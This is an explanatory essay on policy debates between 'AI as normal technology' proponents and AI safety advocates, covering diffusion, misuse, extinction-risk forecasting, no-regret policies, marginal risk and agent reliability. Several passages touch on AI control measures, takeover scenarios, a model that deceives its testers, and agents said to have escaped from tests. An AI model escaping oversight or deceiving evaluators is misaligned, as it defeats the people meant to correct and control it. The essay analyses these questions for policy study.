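# What the "AI as Normal Technology" Skeptics Recommend, and Where AI Safety Advocates Agree

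## The normal technology view and the safety view

"AI as normal technology" is the view that AI will change society over decades, about as much as electricity or the internet did, and will stay under human control without drastic new policy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, named the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. The Ezra Klein Show called the essay "extremely influential" in its notes to *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan.

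The main opposition to the normal technology view comes from safety advocates, whose policy proposals start from the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, perhaps by escaping human control. The two camps want some of the same laws, but for different reasons, and those reasons determine how far each camp would go in regulating AI.

### What "normal" means

"AI as Normal Technology" makes three claims. The first is that present AI is a tool, and that comparing it to a humanlike mind is inaccurate and does little to explain AI's effects. The second is a forecast that AI will remain a tool for the foreseeable future, while its economic and social effects unfold over decades. The third is that societies should handle AI as they have handled other powerful general-purpose technologies. A reader can accept one of these claims without the others. Someone who finds the forecast too slow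 may still prefer ordinary lawmaking to emergency powers, and someone who agrees that the chatbots of 2025 were tools may doubt that AI will still be a tool in 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor present the forecast as the median outcome, don't assign it a probability, and leave military AI out of their analysis.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) clarify in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they never used "normal" to mean "mundane" or "predictable". They say "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had made clear what they were arguing against. They expect AI's social effects to be harder to foresee than its technical progress. For instance, the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, while the wave of AI election manipulation that many had predicted did not arrive.

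Narayanan told the magazine Persuasion in a 2026 interview that he also rejects the label "AI skeptic". He has a point, because he and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, whereas a capability skeptic doubts that AI will soon be able to do what the strongest forecasts say. They doubt that those capabilities will transform the economy within a few years, or that capable systems must end up with power over people. "Skeptic" describes only their attitude to forecasts of sudden upheaval or catastrophe.

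### Why the authors expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a laboratory result to an economic effect into stages. Progress in methods, such as the invention of large language models, widens the range of tasks a computer can do. Developers must then turn methods into applications, which are products that firms and consumers can use. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use such a product. Diffusion is the broader process through which use spreads, often with changes to organizations, laws and habits. Each stage can proceed only so fast, so rapid progress in methods does not immediately produce equally rapid change in the economy.

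Reliability often limits the move from methods to applications. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. That loop took over two decades because developers could not safely expand each round of road testing far beyond the last. Test scores do not show this difference. GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, which mostly rewards recall. A lawyer preparing a filing has to make judgments on which competent colleagues would disagree, and no exam score measures that well.

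Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan, Kapoor and their coauthors compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple, decades-old statistical techniques. A sepsis predictor sold by the health-software company Epic illustrates why institutions hesitate. It did well in internal validation but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that would not exist when a warning could still help.

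"AI as Normal Technology" draws on the history of electrification to estimate how long whole economies take to adapt to a new technology. The economist Paul A. David found that the productivity gains from electric power took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

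The evidence about AI itself is more ambiguous. An August 2024 survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers reached only 20 percent in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that generative AI then accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, and that a PC cost far more than a chatbot account. Measured by intensity of use, they argue, generative AI may well have been adopted more slowly than the PC. Their response shows that user counts alone can't settle how fast AI is diffusing, but it doesn't establish that diffusion is slow, and the figures are now two years old.

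Software engineering is a better test, since AI has spread furthest there. Narayanan told Persuasion that AI already writes most code and that the number of employed software engineers is still growing, though perhaps more slowly than before. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes checking the product and taking responsibility for it. AI has reduced the time spent writing code, and the other two parts have grown to fill the time saved. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, objected that this might only reflect the current stage of the technology, and that companies designed around AI from the start could need fewer people for those parts too. The employment record so far favors Narayanan, but a few years of data are weak evidence for a claim that spans decades.

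The normal technology view does not require AI to be weak. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025 and interest in the April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" surged, Narayanan and Kapoor warned new sympathizers that they had perhaps misunderstood it, because neither a weak release nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against the thesis. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor test of the view. The rate at which people adopt AI for consequential tasks is a much better one, and the essay lists it as a key metric to track.

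### Misuse rests on a separate argument

Slow diffusion is not why Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about AI-assisted crime, though many readers assume it is. In a May 2026 essay, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of jobs but rejected their account of danger. Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they separated the two arguments. A hospital that wants to use AI must buy a product, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators, while a criminal who wants to attack the hospital can use a new capability as soon as he can get hold of it.

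Narayanan and Kapoor's view of misuse depends on the offense-defense balance, or whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. They argue that these programs helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders had deeper access to their own systems and used the programs to check them. They think AI can follow this pattern, but they do not promise that it will. They write that early internet worms completely upset the balance for a time and that AI could do so again, leaving places such as schools, hospitals and power grids exposed.

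The reassurance about misuse is weaker than the forecast about jobs, because the slow diffusion that protects workers also delays defenders. A school district that takes years to change its software will take years to adopt AI for its own protection, while an attacker doesn't have to wait. "AI as Normal Technology" therefore calls on governments to help defenders adopt AI, and its optimistic conclusion depends on governments doing so.

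Thompson's split verdict is common. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035, but argues that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves, in their 2025 guide on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, call it coherent to accept their economic case and reject their safety case.

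Another problem is machines that act against their users' wishes. Alignment means changing an AI system itself so that it behaves as people intend. Control means safeguards around the system that should work even if it is not aligned, such as monitoring its actions, giving it access only to what a task requires, or installing a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a set threshold. The guide's central safety claim is that control without alignment is possible, does not look especially hard, and needs no scientific breakthrough. This claim assumes that organizations will not entrust important decisions to a system until it has proved itself on lesser ones. The authors argue that a system that misreads its instructions will therefore fail early, when failure does little harm. They say less about a system that does harm while its developer is still testing it. In September 2026, after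 AI agents had escaped from such tests, the authors returned to what companies owe the public.

### The safety view and *AI 2027*

Both camps can start from the same scenario, in which AI systems become more capable, gain power through their capabilities, and people lose control of them. Safety advocates of the kind the 2025 essay describes doubt that anyone can stop very capable systems from gaining power, so they hope alignment will keep powerful systems from acting against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust alignment as a main defense and think people can keep capable systems from gaining dangerous power. Much of the policy dispute is about which of these two approaches a government should rely on.

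The best-known statement of the safety view, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), appeared eleven days before the normal technology essay. It predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did, and it tells a detailed story of how such AI might arrive. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. Scott Alexander, a blogger and coauthor, summarized the story in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In Alexander's summary, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, which produces better agents that speed it up further. This "intelligence explosion" passes the human level around the middle of 2027 and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best people, by early 2028. The US government draws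 the AI companies into a relationship like the one it has with defense contractors, China steals the trained parameters of the leading American model, and an arms race follows.

The story depends on what coauthor Eli Lifland described on the Lawfare podcast as a superhuman coder, a system as good as the best human programmer but much faster and cheaper. If such a system greatly raises research productivity, years of progress might take months, and institutions that need years to respond would be too late.

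*AI 2027* is a scenario, which is a weaker claim than a forecast of each event in it. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that detail makes any particular story less likely to come true. The scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began writing. Both camps can cite Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions for 2026, which Narayanan and Kapoor judged eerily accurate about the technology and mostly wrong about its social effects.

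Alexander treats self-improving AI as a central point of dispute, but Narayanan and Kapoor scarcely discussed it in 2025. They thought the field was nowhere near it. They also argued that it would not lead to superintelligence, because some obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie in the outside world, where better technical design cannot remove them. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does start improving itself.

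If the safety view is right, waiting for demonstrated harm could mean waiting too long. Its advocates do not share a single platform, but their main proposals are these:

- duties on developers to disclose what their models can do and what precautions they take;
- testing of models by outsiders, especially before release;
- more research on alignment;
- licenses to build or distribute powerful models, and in some versions a ban on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them;
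- limits on computing power, through export controls on advanced chips or surveillance of the data centers that train models;
- a slower pace of development.

A slower pace has recently gained support inside the AI industry. The podcaster Liron Shapira's links for *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* include *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees of AI laboratories, and an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls for a slowdown and chip controls. Narayanan and Kapoor support disclosure and auditing. They oppose most nonproliferation policies, which limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI and which, in their classification, include licenses, chip controls and bans on open-weight models. They want resilience instead, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

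### How the camps hardened

Safety advocates organized first. Their opponents came together in 2024, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, largely during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some opponents were companies protecting their own interests. Others were scholars and advocates of technological progress. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, the main objection for many of these was that the government would exceed its legitimate authority, because the bill's justification persuaded only people who already believed its unstated premises about AI.

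That is one side's account, and supporters of SB 1047 would presumably tell it differently. It helps explain why Narayanan and Kapoor care so much about how a government justifies a restriction, and why they judge a policy partly by whether people who disagree about the future of AI could all accept it. The two camps kept talking after the fight over the bill. In the year to September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor held eight to ten moderated conversations with people from the other side. By then they were also drafting a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, which came out that November.

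## Choosing policy when experts disagree about the future

The two camps' forecasts cannot both be right. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, their joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out both. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the camps will converge, because the two sides disagree about what counts as evidence as well as about AI. Lawmakers would then have to act without an expert consensus. They could look for a compromise, or weigh each policy's costs and benefits by the probability of each future. Narayanan and Kapoor reject both approaches.

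### The limits of compromise

"AI as Normal Technology," an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, begins its case against compromise with what each future would require. If the danger is a superintelligence that escapes control, safety depends on keeping powerful AI in a few hands, where governments can watch it. If AI is a normal technology, the danger comes mainly from those who use it for their own ends. Some are terrorists or hostile states, but most are firms whose practices widen inequality. Protecting against them requires preventing any group from accumulating too much power, often by making powerful AI more widely available.

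A measure can therefore reduce the risk in one future and increase it in the other. Restricting access might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate the market. Promoting open-source AI would help defenders and smaller competitors but might lead to the release of a system that nobody can control. A compromise may protect against neither danger.

This argument applies only to measures that help in one future and hurt in the other. Narayanan and Kapoor see no need for the camps to compromise on transparency, which helps in both futures, although lawmakers still have to balance the interests of industry against those of outsiders. They call compromise on research funding healthy, since a government can fund studies of superintelligence and everyday misuse at the same time.

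Even where two policies really conflict, a compromise can be smarter than an average of the two. A legislature could require licenses for only the most dangerous models and leave the rest open. That would work if it could identify those models in advance, but training cost is a poor guide. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, point out that SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. This objection to the compromise is practical, and it would weaken if regulators found a better way to identify dangerous models.

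### Where probabilities of catastrophe come from

Cost-benefit analysis multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each policy, and favors the policy with the highest total. The loss from a catastrophe is so large that the choice depends almost entirely on how likely the catastrophe is. A one percent chance of billions of deaths could justify enormous spending and perhaps a halt to AI development, while a one in a million chance might not. Some people also count everyone who would never be born after an extinction, which can make the loss so large that any probability above zero is enough to determine the choice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell makes it rational to believe in God.

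In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider three possible bases for estimating p, the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

An inductive estimate uses the record of similar past events, called a reference class. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the result by 20 percent. For extinction by AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The lack of a record doesn't favor optimists either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal notes that a trend line of deaths from AI would probably yield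 a very low chance of extinction, but that the trend would describe current AI, while the worry is about future systems.

A deductive estimate uses a precise model of how the event would happen. Scientists can make one for asteroid impacts because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger, rarer ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if they are right, they can't infer from this whether people would lose control of such an AI.

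That leaves subjective judgment, and informed people's judgments differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent, with a median of 3 percent. The forecasters' median was 0.38 percent, and three quarters of them said 1 percent or less. Few people changed their minds, although the organizers paid for successful persuasion. It is also hard to tell what people mean by these numbers. Lina Khan, for example, described her estimate of 15 percent as techno-optimistic when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission.

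Governments would find it difficult to choose forecasters by their track records, because a forecaster could exaggerate the probability of rare disasters a thousandfold and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does too, but never reports less than 1 percent (ε = 0.01), so G overstates the probability of every rarer event. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only one event in a hundred. Their average scores then differ by roughly ε² on the logarithmic score, a standard measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, while luck moves individual scores far more. F would need about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, to have a 95 percent chance of outscoring G. On the Brier score, which uses squared errors, F would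 need about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

Those huge numbers depend partly on the assumption that F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out. On the logarithmic score, about a hundred thousand shared questions would be enough, or about a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 percent. This helps less with forecasts of extinction than with forecasting in general, because skill at predicting other rare events may not carry over to AI, and no one would survive to score a correct forecast of extinction.

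Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about AI catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk but set those aside, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should carry the burden of proof. That is a fair rule for deciding whether an estimate justifies a restriction, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

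A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied to the essay in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. It argues that probabilities make people accountable, because anyone can check who has predicted AI progress well, and that governments can use them alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor welcome forecasts of milestones such as economic effects, and they do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability. But they deny that success at forecasting milestones shows any skill at predicting extinction.

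### Speculative risk and the burden of justification

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that its true size may be zero and that further observation or research could find out. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Leaving aside any attempt to deflect it, the asteroid was either going to hit or going to miss. The 2 percent reflected what the astronomers didn't yet know, and further measurements settled the question. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 percent, that risk is not speculative in this sense. War depends on events that have not happened yet, so more observation now will not remove much of the uncertainty.

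The skeptics put catastrophic misalignment in the same category as the asteroid because the stories about it rest on assumptions that research can check. In the best-known story, a company tells an AI to make paperclips, and the AI seizes the world's resources to make as many as possible. This assumes a company would give great power to a system that takes instructions so literally. Studies of how companies test and deploy AI could show whether that is plausible.

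The comparison with YR4 supports more research, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as small. Astronomers kept measuring when the chance of impact was only 2 percent. They also had a sound method for estimating that chance and a date by which they needed an answer, and nobody has either for AI. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project, rejects the idea that one can "carve out" a category of speculative risk and then give it less priority. This criticism applies to policymakers who take "speculative" to mean "unlikely", but it applies less to a government that uses the label to decide what to study first, provided that the studies finish in time.

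The other reason for caution about restrictions comes from political philosophy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans open-weight models owes a justification to the researchers and companies who lose access to them, and a forecaster's hunch is a weak justification. Funding better defenses against the same danger avoids this problem because it restricts nobody. Cost-benefit analysis would compare both policies in the same terms, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no clear way to quantify the harm of violating the principle.

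*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) proposes a sliding scale for justifying policy. A measure needs stronger justification when it responds to harms that have not yet occurred, burdens people who are not responsible for those harms, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

A safety advocate can appeal to the same principle. If a company releases a dangerous model, other people bear some of the risk, and they could reasonably reject the company's controversial belief that the model is safe. Governments already act on this reasoning when they review medical devices before hospitals use them. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that precaution is sometimes warranted, so their principle mainly determines who has to produce evidence and leaves open how much evidence would be enough.

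### The test for a no-regret policy

Narayanan and Kapoor propose two tests in place of compromise and cost-benefit analysis. Value pluralism means preferring policies that people with very different values can accept, and avoiding restrictions on freedom that some of them could reasonably reject. Robustness means preferring policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

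A no-regret policy is one that would be better than doing nothing whether Narayanan and Kapoor or safety advocates are right about AI's future. Legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies is a good candidate, because a company might conceal a biased hiring tool in the first case and a model that deceives its testers in the second. To identify such policies, the two camps need to agree roughly on what a measure would do in each future, but not on which future is more likely.

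The 2024 essay called for policies that are helpful on balance "even if the risk is negligible". A commenter objected that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. The 2025 robustness test covers both cases. Narayanan and Kapoor count three of their four groups of resilience measures as no-regret, but acknowledge that the fourth, which includes promoting open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control.

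The example below uses made-up payoffs to show what the test can do. Suppose there are only two possible worlds, one in which AI is a normal technology and one in which superintelligence arrives, and let p be the probability of the second. Doing nothing scores zero in both.

| Measure | Normal world | Superintelligence world | Expected payoff | Better than doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | +2 | +2 | 2 | at any p |
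| Promoting open weights | +3 | −10 | 3 − 13p | if p is below 0.23 |
| Licensing | −4 | +6 | −4 + 10p | if p is above 0.40 |

If p is the probability of superintelligence, a measure's expected payoff is its normal-world payoff times (1 − p) plus its superintelligence payoff times p. For open weights, that is 3(1 − p) − 10p = 3 − 13p, which is zero when p is 3/13, or about 0.23. Someone who thinks p is 0.1 and someone who thinks it is 0.6 will disagree about open weights and licensing, but both will support transparency. Between 0.23 and 0.40, neither open weights nor licensing is worth adopting.

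With the same numbers, a compromise could be worse than doing nothing in both worlds. If a government promoted open weights and licensing at half strength each, and the payoffs also halved, it would score −0.5 in the normal world and −2 in the superintelligence world. This result depends on the payoffs. If open weights lost only 5 points in the superintelligence world, the compromise would gain half a point there.

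Transparency is safe in this example, but it isn't always the best single choice. Open weights are better if p is below about 0.08, and licensing is better if p is above 0.60. This matters a great deal when measures compete for the same money, but hardly at all while a government can adopt transparency alongside other measures.

Suppose that spending on cyber defense is worth +3 in the normal world and +1 in the superintelligence world, while spending on alignment research is worth +1 and +5. Both are no-regret policies, but a government that can afford only one needs some view about p, the probability of the superintelligence world. The expected value is 3 − 2p for cyber defense and 1 + 4p for alignment research. These are equal at p = 1/3, so the government should choose cyber defense below that point and alignment research above it.

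Decision theory offers rules that don't require probabilities, but these rules can lead to different budgets, so officials who refuse to debate p would still have to debate which rule to use. Assume that the government can split the money and that benefits rise in proportion to spending. A rule that makes the worst outcome as good as possible would give alignment research one third of the budget. A rule that minimizes the largest possible regret, the gap between what the government got and the best it could have had, would give it two thirds.

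### Whether refusing a probability implies one

Narayanan and Kapoor go beyond no-regret policies in one respect, recommending that governments cautiously promote competition and open models for now, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently. With the payoffs above, that is the right choice only if p is below 0.23. A critic can say that they do hold a low probability and have merely declined to write it down. The commenter on their 2024 essay raised the related problem that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would increase it.

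Their best reply is that a choice alone does not reveal a probability. The threshold of 0.23 comes from an assumed loss of 10 in the superintelligence world. With a loss of 2, promoting open weights would be worthwhile up to p = 0.60, and with a loss of 100, only up to about 0.03. The payoffs are as uncertain as p, so the critic can infer only that the recommendation rules out some combinations of the two. Governments also have reasons for acting that don't depend on expected payoffs. A court can acquit a defendant because the prosecution has not proved its case, without estimating how likely he is to be guilty. Similarly, a legislature can refuse to ban open models because nobody has justified a ban to the people it would bind.

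This reply is a good defense of leaving open models alone but a weaker defense of promoting them, because withholding a subsidy does not restrict anyone's freedom. Promoting them is also hard to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that nobody can control a model's spread once its weights are public, so a later change in policy would affect only models not yet released.

### Building capacity before deciding

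In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI, and Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow there, respond to the same uncertainty from the safety side. They see a real possibility that within ten years AI will bring a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution, a premise Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute. They add that AI's capabilities, benefits and risks are deeply uncertain, that a technology with major military uses will inevitably need some oversight, and that competent institutions take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation now and prepare to regulate well later.

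Winter and Bullock think a pure free-market approach fails if AI becomes as important militarily as nuclear weapons, since almost nobody would let private individuals buy those freely. They also think governments are bad at regulating technology in advance. For example, the US Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Winter and Bullock recommend disclosure by AI companies, outside audits, whistleblower protections, government testing of models, better security against theft, and hiring more experts. Narayanan and Kapoor support several of these measures.

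The proposal is radical because Winter and Bullock would have governments spend an almost unlimited amount on these preparations. They argue that even if there is a 95 percent chance that the money for a given measure is wasted, a 5 percent chance of some positive impact on so important a transition would justify it many times over. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation, and the 5 percent has no firmer basis than an estimate of extinction risk. The calculation also leaves out how large the positive impact would be, so nobody can say how much a 5 percent chance of it is worth.

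Still, Winter and Bullock use the calculation to justify spending, which needs less justification than coercion under Narayanan and Kapoor's principles. Winter and Bullock are more careful about using the same logic to justify restrictions. They accept in theory that a small chance of an infinite loss can outweigh a finite benefit, but reply that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its possible benefits may be just as large.

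Even with an unlimited budget, officials would have to set priorities between cyber defense and alignment research, because experts are scarce too. An expert who spends the year testing new models cannot also spend it securing hospital networks. Winter and Bullock call recruitment the most important part of building capacity, and they note that private companies can pay many times what governments do.

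Whether capacity is a no-regret policy depends on the kind of capacity. Winter and Bullock concede that if AI progress stalls, most of their measures would be redundant and taxpayers would have lost some money. A government that misused new powers would do more damage. Because of this danger, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list, and they cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as an apparent abuse of such powers. They do want agencies to be able to update the definition of a "frontier model", so that laws don't become obsolete as SB 1047 would have. But an agency that can redefine whom a law covers can also extend it too far, so testing models and hiring experts are more clearly no-regret policies.

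In a web preview of their essay, Winter and Bullock argue that optimists and pessimists should agree on building capacity even if they would use it differently. Narayanan and Kapoor have a particular reason to agree, because their advice to promote open models comes with a promise that governments will be ready to change course, and governments could not keep that promise without experts or information. Winter and Bullock suggest writing some rules in advance that take effect only when a specified event occurs, but they do not propose one. Narayanan and Kapoor have not said how much evidence should persuade a government to stop promoting open models.

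## Reducing uncertainty through research and measurement

Governments need current evidence to decide when to change their AI policies. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make collecting this evidence a policy goal in its own right, alongside increasing AI's benefits and reducing its harms.

A small calculation shows why people with very different expectations could support that goal. With the made-up payoffs from the earlier table and a probability of superintelligence, p, of 0.3, neither promoting open-weight models nor requiring licenses is worth doing. If the government could first find out which world it was in, it would promote open models in the normal world, for a payoff of 3, and require licenses in the superintelligence world, for a payoff of 6. Its expected payoff would be 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.9. Finding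 out first is also better at any other p between 0 and 1. Research is therefore a no-regret policy, provided that it can answer the question in time.

### What the authors want governments to do

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI safety research focuses too much on what models can do and too little on what happens once people use them. In their view, researchers know strikingly little about how attackers use AI. A laboratory test can show that a model writes convincing scam emails, but an email provider also needs to know whether scammers use the model, for which tasks, and whether it earns them more money. Databases of AI incidents help only a little because they draw on news reports, and so contain what journalists found newsworthy.

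Research funding alone isn't enough, because researchers still can't see the usage records that AI companies keep. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also want governments to monitor AI's use, risks and failures, by regulation if necessary. They call such rules "evidence-seeking policies".

The skeptics want policymakers to tell researchers which kinds of evidence they can act on, and they want more work that combines scattered findings. They also recommend adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree design and run a study together. These could be particularly useful in AI policy, where the two camps disagree about what counts as evidence. Opponents who agree on a test beforehand will find it harder to dismiss the result.

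Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor would judge every AI policy partly by the evidence it yields. This standard doesn't always favor the policies they prefer. Open-weight models let outside researchers study AI risks more closely, but a company that keeps its model on its own servers can more easily monitor how people use it.

### Marginal risk, step by step

A chatbot that gives accurate answers about dangerous pathogens sounds alarming, but the same answers may be a web search away. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step method for assessing it. An analyst could apply it to an open-weight model that answers questions about pathogens like this:

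1. Identify the threat. The analyst specifies who might attack, with what resources, and how the model would help. An amateur working alone is a different threat from a state laboratory.
2. Assess the risk without the model. Accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic is already on the internet, so the analyst estimates how far the attacker could get with that.
3. Assess the existing defenses. These include limits on who can obtain dangerous materials and equipment.
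4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk. An experimenter could give one group the internet and another group the internet plus the model, then compare their plans. Two studies available by early 2024 found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. If the hard part is making the pathogen, a supplier who refuses to sell the materials can stop an attacker whatever he has learned from a chatbot.
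6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. One assumption might be that the next model will be no better at guiding laboratory work.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to review seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete. They meant that the six studies could not, by themselves, show that open models had increased the risk to society, and they stressed that this didn't make the studies wrong.

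When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method themselves, they found little marginal risk from open models that search software for flaws, but considerable risk from open models that make fake sexual images of real people. Those images were already harming people, the models could run on a laptop, and good defenses were hard to find.

Any such finding goes out of date, so someone has to repeat the fourth step for each generation of models. By mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had both raised their assessments of the biological risk from their new models, so the early 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest.

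The choice of baseline matters too, because analysts who always compare a new model with what is already available could approve a series of small increases that amount to a large one. Suppose ten successive models each raise an amateur's chance of success by 20 percent, the first relative to a search engine and each later one relative to its predecessor. An amateur using the tenth model would be about six times as likely to succeed as one using a search engine.

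Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They also leave out AI takeover, the scenario many safety advocates worry about most. The method is much less useful for dangers without a precedent than for familiar crimes that AI might make easier.

### How dependable agents are

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of progress in AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent.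 By May, METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached.

This is strong evidence that agents' capabilities are growing quickly, at least on the kinds of tasks METR uses. It is weaker evidence of how soon firms will let agents work unattended, because few firms would give a job to an agent that fails half the time. METR also estimates horizons at 80 percent success, but even an agent that succeeds that often may fail in ways its user can't anticipate.

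In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The first set, 165 tasks from GAIA, involves browsing the web and working with files. The second, from τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

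They ran each task five times. They then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and gave the agents' tools a 20 percent chance of failing. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. They used the results to calculate twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability, and safety, which here means how often and how badly an agent breaks rules.

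The metric for consistent outcomes shows how reliability differs from accuracy. An agent's score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it succeeds at that task. One agent might solve every task in four runs out of five, while another always solves the same four fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest. Both are 80 percent accurate, but the first scores 0.36 for consistency and the second scores 1. An employer can keep the second agent away from the tasks it fails, but cannot predict which of the first agent's runs will go wrong.

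Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability, an average that leaves out safety, had improved only slightly over 24 months, much less than accuracy. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when someone reworded the request. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rates more closely. On GAIA, however, they had not become noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

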